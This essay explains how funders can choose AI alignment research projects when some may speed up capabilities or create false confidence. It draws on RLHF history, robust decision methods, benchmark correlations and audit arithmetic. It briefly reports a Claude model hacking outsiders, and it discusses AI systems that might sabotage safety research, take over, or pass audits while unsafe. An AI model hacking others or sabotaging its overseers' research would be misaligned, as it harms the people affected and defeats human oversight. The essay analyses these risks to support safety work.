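# Choosing alignment research portfolios when some projects may increase risk

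## The funding decision and what deep uncertainty means

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence do what people intend. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds that a system should avoid harmful side effects and remain under human oversight and control. Capabilities are what a system is able to do, such as write software or plan an experiment, whether or not anyone wants it done. Charities, governments and AI companies fund alignment research in the hope of making an AI catastrophe less likely, but some of the projects they fund might increase the risk.

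Suppose a foundation has $10 million to divide among a dozen alignment proposals. One team wants to build tools for reading the internal workings of AI models. An adviser to the foundation expects the tools to expose dangerous behavior before a model goes on sale. A second, equally knowledgeable adviser thinks they will mostly help companies build stronger models sooner, or reassure people about an unsafe model. The foundation still has to decide how much to give the project, even if the amount is zero. The way it divides its budget among projects is its portfolio. The disputed project has an uncertain sign, meaning that nobody can say with confidence whether it lowers or raises risk overall.

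Funders have faced this problem in practice. In late 2020, Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gave "sign uncertainty" as a reason for passing over many policy goals. For instance, tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might give the lead in AI to countries with lower safety standards. The organization had also faced the problem in technical alignment grants, though less often.

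The sums have grown since. In its September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) said it had committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. That includes $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organization. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* reported that the OpenAI Foundation, the charity linked to OpenAI, had more than $130 million in grants near completion in spring 2026, with model safety one of four areas. AISI's Alignment Project has raised £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and chose its first 60 grants from more than 800 applications. It has since closed to applicants, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* calls a similar program in 2026 unlikely. The Survival and Flourishing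 Fund is smaller, with about $29 million in AI grants in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

Most of these totals mix alignment with other safety work, so they don't show how much alignment research alone receives. They do show that a few funders provide much of the money. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* gives a best guess of less than $5 billion for all philanthropic funding for AI safety up to mid-2026, and Coefficient Giving expects to commit at least a fifth of that amount in one year. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) conceded that funding in the field was concentrated in the organization and its main backer, Good Ventures, and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. A funder of that size makes a large mistake if it misjudges whether the work it funds raises or lowers risk.

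### Expected value

The textbook way to settle the foundation's choice is to compute an expected value. The funder lists everything that might come of a grant, gives each outcome a probability (p) and a payoff (v), multiplies each pair and adds up the results:

expected value = p₁ × v₁ + p₂ × v₂ + … + pₙ × vₙ

A funder maximizing expected value then chooses the grant with the highest expected net benefit per dollar. In an example from Open Philanthropy, a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise has no effect, so its expected value is 40 units. If the grant also has a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value drops to 20 units. A large benefit is still twice as likely as a large harm, but the cost per unit of expected net benefit doubles from $25,000 to $50,000.

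Suppose that this second grant is the disputed project, and that the same $1 million would buy a sure 15 units from a steadier project. The advisers agree on everything except the chance of harm:

- At 20 percent: (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20, so the disputed project wins.
- At 30 percent: (0.4 × 100) − (0.3 × 100) = 10, so the steady project wins.

The recommendation changes at 25 percent, and past 40 percent the disputed project is worse than leaving the money unspent. Two competent people could easily differ by ten percentage points on a question with hardly any track record. If results grow in proportion to spending, then by this calculation the disputed project should get the whole budget at 24 percent and none of it at 26. Diminishing returns would make this change more gradual, but the recommendation would still depend on a number that the advisers dispute.

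Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, lists what the method assumes. The decision-maker needs a complete table giving the consequence of each available action in each possible state of the world, a single probability distribution over those states, and a single numerical scale for valuing the consequences. A roulette player has all of this, but the foundation's advisers disagree about the probabilities and may also disagree about which entries should be negative. Open Philanthropy, for example, asked whether speeding up AI overall would be good, because faster growth might make politics more cooperative, or bad, because it would leave less time to prepare. If the 100 units of harm stand for faster AI progress, an adviser who welcomes faster progress will count them as a benefit, and the same grant is then worth 60.

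Expected value calculations can account for a chance of harm, but only if the people involved accept the probabilities and agree on which outcomes count as harm.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker et al., 2019) traces the modern distinction between risk and uncertainty to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 used "risk" for what people can calculate and "uncertainty" for what they cannot. A single grant can involve both. A foundation that has made several hundred grants can look up how often projects run late or lose their lead researcher, and budget for it, but no such record exists of how often interpretability tools (tools for reading a model's internals) have brought dangerous AI closer.

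The usual definition of deep uncertainty comes from Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from RAND, an American policy research institute. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things:

1. which model describes how the main forces at work affect one another;
2. which probability distributions to use for the key variables in the model;
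3. how to value the possible outcomes.

Every item on the list applies to the disputed project. The advisers have different models of how a safety tool gets from a published paper into a company's products. Even where they share a model, they assign different probabilities to harm. They might also weigh outcomes differently, if one cares a good deal about the medical benefits of faster AI and the other considers only the chance of catastrophe.

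Because that definition includes cases where people "cannot agree", the foundation faces deep uncertainty if one adviser is quite sure of a figure and an equally well-informed colleague is sure of another. Marchau and colleagues divide uncertainty into levels. The lowest covers small doubts that a planner can safely ignore. Next come cases with usable probabilities, such as choosing a supermarket queue, and then cases with a handful of plausible futures but no odds, such as leaving an umbrella in the car. Uncertainty counts as deep only above these levels, when there are very many plausible futures or nobody can describe the possible futures.

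### From predicting to stress-testing

Most quantitative advice assembles the evidence into a best estimate of the future, then chooses the action that suits it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) call this routine "predict-then-act" in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*. It works when the estimate is accurate and nobody contests it. Otherwise people tend to argue about the forecast and never reach the decision, or they trust a forecast that turns out to be wrong, as the planners of the Channel Tunnel did. Marchau and colleagues recount that most of the traffic studies left out competition from low-cost airlines and price cuts by the ferries, and that twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still had not carried as many passengers as they predicted.

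The alternative is to run the analysis backward. Planners begin with a plan and use a computer model to score it under hundreds or thousands of different sets of assumptions. Each complete set is called a future. They then look for what separates the futures in which the plan does well from those in which it fails. The model only has to be right about what would follow from a given set of assumptions, which is easier than predicting what will happen, though still not trivial.

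A dispute in the US Congress shows the difference. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism, and Congress created a federal guarantee to restore that coverage. When the guarantee came up for renewal in 2007, members wanted to know whether it would cost or save taxpayers money. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost money. They could not model how much a future Congress might pay uninsured owners after a large attack, so they assumed it would pay nothing. Lempert and colleagues ran a model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors. Two factors best separated the cases where the guarantee cost taxpayers money from those where it saved money: the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would later cover. If the official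 estimate had assumed almost any share other than zero, it would have shown a saving.

Congress renewed the guarantee. RAND's analysts say their work played a significant part in the debate, but they are assessing their own influence. Their finding is more credible than that claim, because readers can see for themselves that zero was an odd guess about how a legislature behaves after a disaster.

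Working backward also reduces the number of probabilities anyone has to supply. Helgeson illustrates this with the reservoirs that serve Boston. The planners first set a standard, a 95 percent chance of meeting demand in full in any given year, and then compute which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the existing reservoirs miss it. Climate scientists then need to estimate only the probability that the future climate will be too dry, rather than the odds of every detail. But "too dry" covers both slight and ruinous shortfalls, and the dividing line holds only for the plan being tested. For the foundation's two projects, the dividing line is the 25 percent chance of harm, so its advisers can debate whether the true chance is above or below that instead of debating exact figures.

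A plan that comes through such tests is robust. For Lempert and colleagues that means it performs reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures and by the differing values of the people involved. An optimal plan is the best one for a single set of expectations. A robust plan may not be the best in any future. Here is the expected value of $1 million spent in three ways, if results grow in proportion to money:

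| Portfolio | Chance of harm 10% | Chance of harm 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All to the disputed project | 30 | −10 |
| Half to each | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| All to the steady project | 15 | 15 |

The even split is never the best option, but it meets a standard of doing some good in either case, and it keeps much of the gain that the first adviser hopes for. If the foundation instead requires at least 10 units in either case, only the steady project qualifies, and if it requires 20, no option does. Robustness therefore depends on a standard that somebody has to choose. It is also not the same as caution. The steady project looks safe here because the example makes its 15 units certain, and few real projects offer that certainty.

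Stress-testing takes time and money, which its benefits do not always justify. Marchau and colleagues expect it to be worthwhile when the uncertainty is deep, there are many options, and the system is too complex for experts to link actions to results by intuition. A foundation deciding whether to accept one small proposal does not have many options, and would do better to talk it over. A foundation that can choose how much of a large budget to give to each of many projects, and when, probably meets all three conditions.

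### The case for stating probabilities anyway

Bayesians hold that a rational person's beliefs come in degrees that obey the laws of probability. They will say that the foundation is still relying on a probability, because if it funds the disputed project ahead of the steady one, it acts as though the chance of harm were below 25 percent. In their view, leaving the figure unstated only protects it from criticism. Marchau and colleagues report the same dispute in climate science. Some researchers hold that nobody can derive reliable probabilities for future climates, and others answer that if the experts decline to give any, people who know less will make up their own. Open Philanthropy sides with the Bayesians, presenting its treatment of sign uncertainty as normal cost-benefit analysis.

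Much of this is right, and stress-testing can accommodate it. The methods allow probabilities but introduce them only after the analysis has shown which ones matter. Lempert and colleagues ask what one would have to believe to reject option A and choose option B. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) describes an early example, in which Robalino and Lempert studied whether governments should add technology subsidies to a carbon tax. They scored the policies across a sample of 1,611 combinations of assumptions. They then mapped which policy did best as two probabilities varied, the probability that climate damage would be high and the probability that the economy would depart from classical assumptions about learning and returns to scale. Combining the tax and subsidy was preferable when both probabilities were moderate or large. Readers can use the map to see which policy does best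 under their own estimates of the two probabilities.

The foundation cannot use the map to decide which beliefs to hold. If one adviser puts the chance of harm at 15 percent and the other at 35, knowing that the better choice changes at 25 percent does not settle which adviser is right. Demanding a single number would not help much either. The two estimates average 25 percent, where the expected values tie, and the average leaves out the fact that each adviser thinks the choice is clear.

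Mogensen and Thorstad raise a subtler form of the same worry, that a measure of robustness may implicitly be a probability measure. If the foundation tests chances of harm of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, the disputed project beats the steady one in two of the five futures. If it adds 5 and 15 percent to the list, the disputed project wins in four of seven, although nothing about the project has changed. Anyone who ranks portfolios by such a count is treating every listed future as equally likely, so the choice of futures unintentionally sets the odds. Mogensen and Thorstad think the worry may have an answer. In the meantime, the foundation can rely on the 25 percent line, which doesn't change when more futures are added to the list.

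## How alignment research can speed up AI capabilities

One of the foundation's advisers fears that the disputed interpretability project will help companies build stronger models sooner. This is a concern about capability spillover, the part of a safety project's result that speeds up AI development by making systems more powerful or more useful. Some spillover is almost unavoidable because customers and alignment researchers often object to the same faults. For example, a model that ignores instructions is both a safety problem and a poor product, so fixing that fault also makes the model easier to sell.

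A safety project can speed up AI in several ways:

- It can produce a method that makes models more useful. Customers then pay more for them, and companies spend the money on building stronger ones.
- It can produce an insight that improves training. Scaling laws, for example, are formulas that predict how much a language model improves with more data and computing power. They came from an OpenAI team under Dario Amodei, who had earlier co-written an influential paper on AI safety problems.
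- It can attract money and talent. An impressive demonstration brings in investors, and a respected safety team helps a company recruit engineers for its other work.
- It can produce tools that automate research in general. Software that runs alignment experiments can usually run other AI experiments too.

The disputed project could do harm in more than one of these ways. If the tools show why a model goes wrong in long calculations, engineers can use the finding to train a better one, and a good demonstration might also attract investors. The team could keep such findings to itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment group, made secrecy its default out of concern that its findings could speed up capabilities. *What just happened?* (2026), a history of the field by former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher Richard Ngo, describes a researcher known as Janus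 who knew about chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to reason step by step before it answers, more than a year before it became widespread. Janus kept fairly quiet about it, apparently for fear of speeding up AI.

Researchers seldom get credit for this kind of restraint. Jan Kulveit, whose group in Prague studies the alignment of complex systems, replied to Ngo that the group decided in 2023 not to write up several promising ideas for making language models more capable. The group then had trouble getting funding.

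### The case of human feedback

The best-documented example of spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Engineers train it on a huge collection of writing to guess what comes next, which gives it a great deal of knowledge but doesn't make it answer questions reliably. RLHF corrects this in three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and engineers train the model to imitate them. This step on its own is supervised fine-tuning.
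2. The model produces several answers to each new request, and human labelers rank them. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score that predicts the rankings.
3. The first model answers more requests and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The scores have a precise meaning. If the reward model gives answer A a score of r(A) and answer B a score of r(B), then it predicts that

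chance that a labeler prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers either one is 50 percent. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the labelers' choices as closely as possible.

Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 for a safety reason. He expected people to have trouble controlling AI systems whose work was too complicated for them to judge. But most researchers thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical even for simple tasks, so they took little interest in what would go wrong with hard ones. Christiano (2023) explains in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that he wanted a working basic version so that people could find its flaws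 and study remedies, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. The first experiments taught software simple behaviors in toy environments. Geoffrey Irving, who had also joined OpenAI in 2017, led the extension to language models, and the company released the results as InstructGPT in 2022.

OpenAI reported that its labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, pointed out to Ngo that the comparison probably overstates InstructGPT's advantage, since OpenAI had tuned it to labelers' preferences. Still, although the small model didn't acquire the large one's knowledge, a safety technique had made it more pleasant to use than a much more expensive model.

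ChatGPT followed in November 2022. It drew on InstructGPT's methods and on code from WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a model browse the internet. Ngo, then at OpenAI, recalls the researcher John Schulman presenting WebGPT as alignment work, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest. This argument was enough to attract several safety-minded colleagues. The browsing worked poorly, so OpenAI left it out of ChatGPT and kept the question-and-answer format. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, faster growth than any earlier consumer application, and investors put many billions of dollars into AI.

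### How much difference it made

Christiano accepts that his work sped up AI, but thinks the effect was small. He guesses that his work on human feedback and early language models between 2017 and 2020 brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He attributes ChatGPT's success mainly to its chat format, its easy access, and the fact that the public didn't know what language models could already do. He thinks supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that other people would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially.

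Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited RLHF with at least half of that effect. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano then estimated that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would have come one to four weeks later without the ChatGPT release. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected much of the money to go straight into AGI research and feared a race between Google and Microsoft.

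These are rough guesses by two well-informed people, and they differ by a factor of four or more. The evidence on whether supervised training would have worked as well as RLHF is also mixed. Christiano had seen only modest differences between two OpenAI models from 2022, one trained with supervised learning and the other with RLHF. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for hostile replies in early 2023 and had apparently been trained without RLHF. But that account of its training was an outsider's guess, and another commenter blamed the replies on careless training. The InstructGPT results count against Christiano's view if the larger model in the comparison had already received supervised training, which is how Ngo reads the published chart.

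A funder who discounts a project's harm because others would soon have done the same work has to discount its benefit for the same reason. A critic told Christiano that if others would have done his research anyway, it had made no difference for good or ill. He answered that doing things sooner matters. It does, but getting a technique a year early adds a year of both safety research and commercial use.

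Ngo blames safety-minded researchers for advancing the frontier at three leading companies, and their work on human feedback is only part of that history. At OpenAI, Amodei argued for larger language models partly because alignment research needed them, and led the scaling of GPT-3's training to 10,000 chips. Irving moved to DeepMind, which had paid little attention to language models, and helped start its first large one in 2020. He later led work on a chatbot that used RLHF. Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Its first paper presented the forerunner of its Claude models as a way to tackle alignment directly. Many of the rivals who would supposedly have done the work anyway were therefore alignment researchers using the same excuse.

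Ngo criticizes the reasoning behind all this, though he doesn't claim to know that it did more harm than good. People can nearly always imagine some future in which their project helps, and he thinks that money, prestige and the wish to matter influenced which futures they found convincing. He compares them to investors who recognize a stock market bubble but are sure they will sell before it bursts.

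Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, found many of the examples fair but said that Ngo had left out the benefits. Marks argued that today's models cause far less harm than they could, and that they write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. He thinks safety work, including the choice to build on language models, deserves some of the credit. Ngo attributed most of this to luck and doubted that anyone could reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. But after learning that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and a severe critic of AI companies, had praised a follow-up paper on human feedback, Ngo wrote that the work had perhaps been a reasonable bet that only looked bad in hindsight.

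The history is strong evidence that alignment research can speed up capabilities, and that the effect can be large. It is much weaker evidence about whether alignment research helps or harms overall, because nobody has measured the benefits. Ngo's suspicion of motives is still useful to funders, because applicants have a strong incentive to believe their projects will help.

### Whether faster progress now means slower progress later

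Some researchers argue that speeding up AI can reduce its risks. They worry about an overhang, meaning unused potential, such as spare computing power, that developers could exploit very quickly once they had a reason to. Christiano argued that holding back RLHF would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. He would rather the first AI systems able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because lower initial spending leaves more room for a sudden increase.

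The argument is about the speed of progress at a given level of capability, so it can hold even if dangerous AI arrives sooner. Suppose that safety research is most productive in the last stretch before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can study systems that are nearly dangerous. If developers hold back, this stretch begins in eight years and lasts for one. If they press ahead, it begins in four years and lasts for two. Pressing ahead gains one productive year and loses four ordinary ones, so it is better for safety research only if one year in that last stretch is more valuable than four earlier years. This could be true, because governments and researchers may take the problem far more seriously by then.

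But pressing ahead lengthens the final stretch only if something still limits progress then. Advocates usually expected that limit to be the supply of chips. Ngo objects that early progress persuades investors to pay for more chips, and cites a figure that AI investment made up 39 percent of US real economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing that faster research would reduce an overhang of computing power. Ngo says he later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories. Safety advocates have also given reasons to speed up algorithmic progress, investment, and even visas for AI researchers, usually assuming that some other bottleneck would still limit progress.

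AI systems might also improve their own software without new chips. Defenders of the overhang argument replied to Ngo that even this self-improvement would be slower if it happened early, with fewer chips available. Another commenter expected it to coincide with the steepest growth in chip supply, which would be about the worst possible time. Marks defends much of Christiano's other reasoning but finds the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect". *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, an essay on the same dispute, accepts that speeding up AI might sometimes be necessary but requires much stronger evidence than this argument provides.

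The argument is coherent, but it has become less convincing as a general excuse. An applicant who relies on it should be able to name the limit that will slow progress later and explain why more money won't remove it.

### Why a good ratio can still lose time

Researchers often defend projects that may advance capabilities by arguing that they advance alignment more. Nate Soares of MIRI built a simple model to show how this argument can fail. Suppose that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 are parallel, meaning that they can be split among many people in pieces of five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four tasks that take 25 years each. The four tasks can be done at the same time, but extra staff can't shorten any of them because each step depends on the one before.

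Suppose AGI is 26 years away, and a project would complete all the parallel research but bring AGI two years closer.

| | Without the project | With the project |
|---|---|---|
| Years until AGI | 26 | 24 |
| Parallel research | Still to do | All 900 person-years done |
| Time needed for the sequential tasks | 25 years | 25 years |
| Can alignment be ready in time? | Yes, if others do the parallel work | No |

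An alignment project can complete nine-tenths of the research and still make success impossible if it leaves too little time for the rest. Soares thinks real alignment research includes a lot of work that must be done in sequence. He compares it to general relativity, which needed someone to spend years rebuilding the basic concepts, and notes that some sciences had to wait for a new generation to grow up with half-right ideas and replace them. Studying how existing models behave is easier to divide among many researchers, so he expects the typical "two units of safety for one of capabilities" project to save labor, which is plentiful, by using up time, which is scarce.

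The numbers are only illustrative. If AGI is five years away, a 25-year task can't be finished with or without the project, but the same problem would arise for a task that takes four and a half years. In the 25-year example, losing two years turns success into failure only if AGI would otherwise have arrived in 25 to 27 years. If it was 40 years away, the sequential tasks would still be finished, and if it was 20 years away, they would fail anyway. A funder who thought every date from 10 to 50 years away equally likely would give the 25-to-27-year range a 5 percent chance. The funder would have to weigh that against the chance that AGI arrives later and the project supplies parallel work that nobody else would have done. If a project brings AGI forward by only days, as Christiano guesses about his own, the range shrinks to days as well.

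Another objection is that the sequential work may not be able to start yet. Christiano expects most effective safety research to happen when people have systems close to posing a risk. If the key tasks have to wait for such systems, faster progress brings forward both the start and the deadline, and might not shorten the time between them. Soares doubts that this period will last more than a handful of years, which he considers too short for deep conceptual work. AI systems might also do some of that work faster than people can, so the 25 years might not be fixed.

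Soares makes an exception for mathematical theories of how agents reason. He thinks this work could also advance capabilities, but that it is more sequential and the researchers doing it are more likely to keep dangerous results private. The exception depends on his judgments about which research is sequential and whom to trust, and a funder could reasonably disagree with them.

A commenter on Ngo's essay reached a similar conclusion from commercial incentives. Companies will eventually fix any fault that drives customers away, so a safety researcher who fixes it first mostly makes the next model arrive sooner. The extra years of work are more useful on problems that are hard to explain or sell. Another commenter replied that a fault obvious enough for a company to fix may still be too obscure to make governments stop and wait for a solution, so early work that makes the danger clear could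 be valuable even if it helps the company.

### Measuring the overlap

A funder might hope to measure safety separately from capabilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the standard safety benchmarks, which are scored sets of questions or tasks, can do this. The title refers to presenting an improvement in capabilities as progress on safety.

Researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This combination accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation, so the researchers used it as a general capability score. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, and a tiny version of Qwen 1.5 scored −7.56.

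The researchers then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a figure near zero that they were unrelated. They did the same with the amount of computation used in training, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the models. These are the results for two popular tests of alignment with human preferences:

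| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (AI judges score conversations) | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena (users vote between two answers) | 62.1% | 61.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything under 40 percent as low. By that standard, MT-Bench looks like another test of general ability. A company could raise its "alignment" score by training a bigger model without doing any safety work. The researchers also collected intuitive arguments for and against treating various topics as separate from capabilities, and found them a poor guide to which benchmarks were actually separate. They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability.

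One of the study's authors, commenting on Ngo's essay in 2026, summarized the result as high correlations for about half of the safety benchmarks. The models in the sample are now at least two years old. A reader asked for figures on models from 2025 and 2026, but no one in the discussion provided any, so a funder shouldn't assume that the percentages still hold.

Nor do they measure spillover directly. A high correlation means that more capable models tend to score better on a test. It doesn't tell a funder how much a particular project will speed up AI. A project could do well on a test unrelated to capability and still lead to a profitable product, or it could improve a highly correlated score by a method that is no use for anything else. The study helps most with a narrower question, whether an applicant's measure of success would rise even if the project contributed nothing. (A test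 that rises for the wrong reasons can also create false confidence, the other main way for alignment research to backfire.)

### Automating alignment research

The dispute has become more urgent as AI systems have started to do research themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, partly on the grounds that such a system could also work on alignment and on defenses against other AI systems. Google DeepMind's safety plans include a related assumption. According to Rohin Shah in *rohinmshah's Shortform*, the company's paper on its approach mostly just notes that if AI greatly speeds up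 capabilities research, it could speed up safety research to match.

Marks's plan requires each generation of AI to be safe enough not to take over, and capable and honest enough to help people make the next generation safe. If every generation meets these conditions, humans never have to align a vastly superior system on their own. Under this plan, a safety project that makes the next generation slightly less likely to sabotage research, or slightly better at doing it, has value even if it also helps capabilities. Ngo objects that nobody has a reliable signal of how close an AI system is to taking over, so a company could go on believing that the plan was working until it failed.

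Some researchers want to improve the particular AI skills that alignment research needs. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, for instance, argue that handing alignment research to less capable AI systems is safer, so they favor speeding up skills such as reasoning about messy conceptual problems without raising general capabilities too much. Another argument is that alignment research may consist of shorter tasks than capabilities research. If so, AI that can manage tasks that take hours but not those that take months might become useful for alignment before it can transform capabilities research.

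OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing code for inference, the process of running a finished model. Checking on a training run is just as useful for building a stronger model as for studying a safer one. The figures therefore show rapid progress in automating research, but they don't indicate that alignment is benefiting more than capabilities.

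Critics doubt that funders can make AI more useful for alignment research without also speeding up capabilities research. AI systems are bad at judging ideas that can't be checked against a known answer, and this limits both kinds of research. Techniques for getting better answers from existing models can also inspire new training methods, as chain-of-thought prompting did. Faster AI progress would also leave less time for work that AI can't speed up much, such as passing legislation or negotiating international agreements. And an AI that excels at research would be little help with alignment if nobody could trust its results, so these critics would rather fund work on making AI trustworthy first.

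Supporters answer that skills can be narrower than this suggests. Someone could greatly improve a model's command of a rare language without making it better at engineering, and moral philosophy may be similar. They also argue that AI companies already spend so much on coding and mathematics that an outside project can add little there. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. At that rate, one person would spend the foundation's $10 million in about 14 months. But this argument is weaker if outsiders can easily improve a neglected skill that also matters for capabilities, because then the companies have missed something and would learn about it from the project.

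The disagreement is largely about whether training in one skill improves others. At least one critic would reconsider if shown clear examples of a narrow ability improving through a method that didn't work for other abilities. Before paying for the large version, a foundation could pay for a small test that involves training a model on philosophical problems and checking whether it also gets better at AI research. A negative result would not settle whether companies could apply the same training method to other skills.

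## How alignment research can create false confidence

The foundation's second adviser has another worry about the interpretability project, which is that it will reassure people about an unsafe model. False confidence means believing a system is safer than it is because of a test, tool or method that is weaker than it seems. A project can create it without making AI any more capable. The harm comes about in four steps:

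1. Researchers examine an AI system with a tool and find nothing wrong.
2. The developer or a regulator treats this as strong evidence that the system is safe.
3. The developer releases the system, or drops a precaution such as having people check its work.
4. A fault that the tool missed does harm that waiting, or the precaution, would have prevented.

The third step determines how much the tool is to blame. If the company would have released the system anyway, a useless test wasted money but didn't cause the accident.

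Anthropic, which regularly publishes ratings of the risks from its models, has been through at least the first two steps. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company learned belatedly of an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. It then went back and raised its rating of the risk that its models would help someone make known types of chemical or biological weapons.

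A company can pass its confidence on to lawmakers too. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a complaint by the safety advocate Nathan Calvin about a letter from Anthropic to the US Congress. Anthropic's model Claude had hacked outsiders, and the letter blamed these incidents on a faulty setup rather than on the model's goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

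Ordinary safety work can mislead people even when nobody runs a test. Suppose engineers fix every fault that shows up in daily use but miss one that appears only when a system has much more independence. Customers see a steadily improving record, whereas a run of small accidents would have kept them wary. This is mainly a danger if serious failures arrive suddenly rather than building up gradually, in which case each repair prevents some harm along the way.

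### An audit that passes too many unsafe systems

Suppose the disputed project produces an audit, a set of checks that reads a model's internals for signs of dangerous behavior. One in five of the systems that developers bring to it is unsafe. The audit passes 95 percent of the safe systems and 50 percent of the unsafe ones, but the developer believes that it passes only 10 percent of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 systems:

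| | What the developer believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass | 76 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 2 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Chance that a system that passed is unsafe | 2 ÷ 78 = 2.6% | 10 ÷ 86 = 11.6% |

The last row is an application of Bayes' rule. If u is the share of systems that are unsafe, m the share of unsafe systems that the audit passes and s the share of safe systems that it passes, then

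risk after a pass = (u × m) / (u × m + (1 − u) × s)

The developer's policy is to release nothing with more than a 5 percent chance of being unsafe. Without the audit, the risk is 20 percent, so the developer would not release the system. It still would not if it interpreted the audit accurately, because the risk would be 11.6 percent. The developer releases the system only because it overrates the audit.

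The audit has some value, because a pass lowers the risk from 20 percent to 11.6. The developer's mistake is to think that it lowers the risk much further. To avoid this mistake, the developer doesn't need to know the exact miss rate, only whether it is above or below 20 percent, because a pass brings the risk down to 5 percent if the audit passes 20 percent of unsafe systems.

An audit's miss rate can be hard to measure. Researchers need systems that they already know are unsafe, so they may have to build some by planting faults. These faults may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, in which case the measured miss rate would be too low. Suppose the audit catches nine of ten systems with planted faults, which gives an estimated miss rate of 10 percent. An audit that missed half of such faults would do this well only about 1 percent of the time, so the result is good evidence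 that the audit catches most planted faults. It could still miss many natural ones, and testing more planted faults wouldn't correct the error.

### When a sound tool leads to more risk

Now suppose the developer is right and the audit passes only 10 percent of unsafe systems. Total risk could still rise, because the developer might use the extra safety to attempt something more dangerous. Economists call this risk compensation. Drivers with better brakes, for example, may drive faster.

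With the sound audit, a system from the usual batch that passes has a 2.6 percent chance of being unsafe, which is well within the developer's limit. The developer could therefore take on more ambitious systems, of which one in three is unsafe, and a pass would still reduce the risk to 5 percent. The developer would be estimating the risk correctly and following its policy, but the systems it released would be more powerful and could do more damage if they failed. If it did the same with the overrated audit, the true risk after a pass would be about 21 percent.

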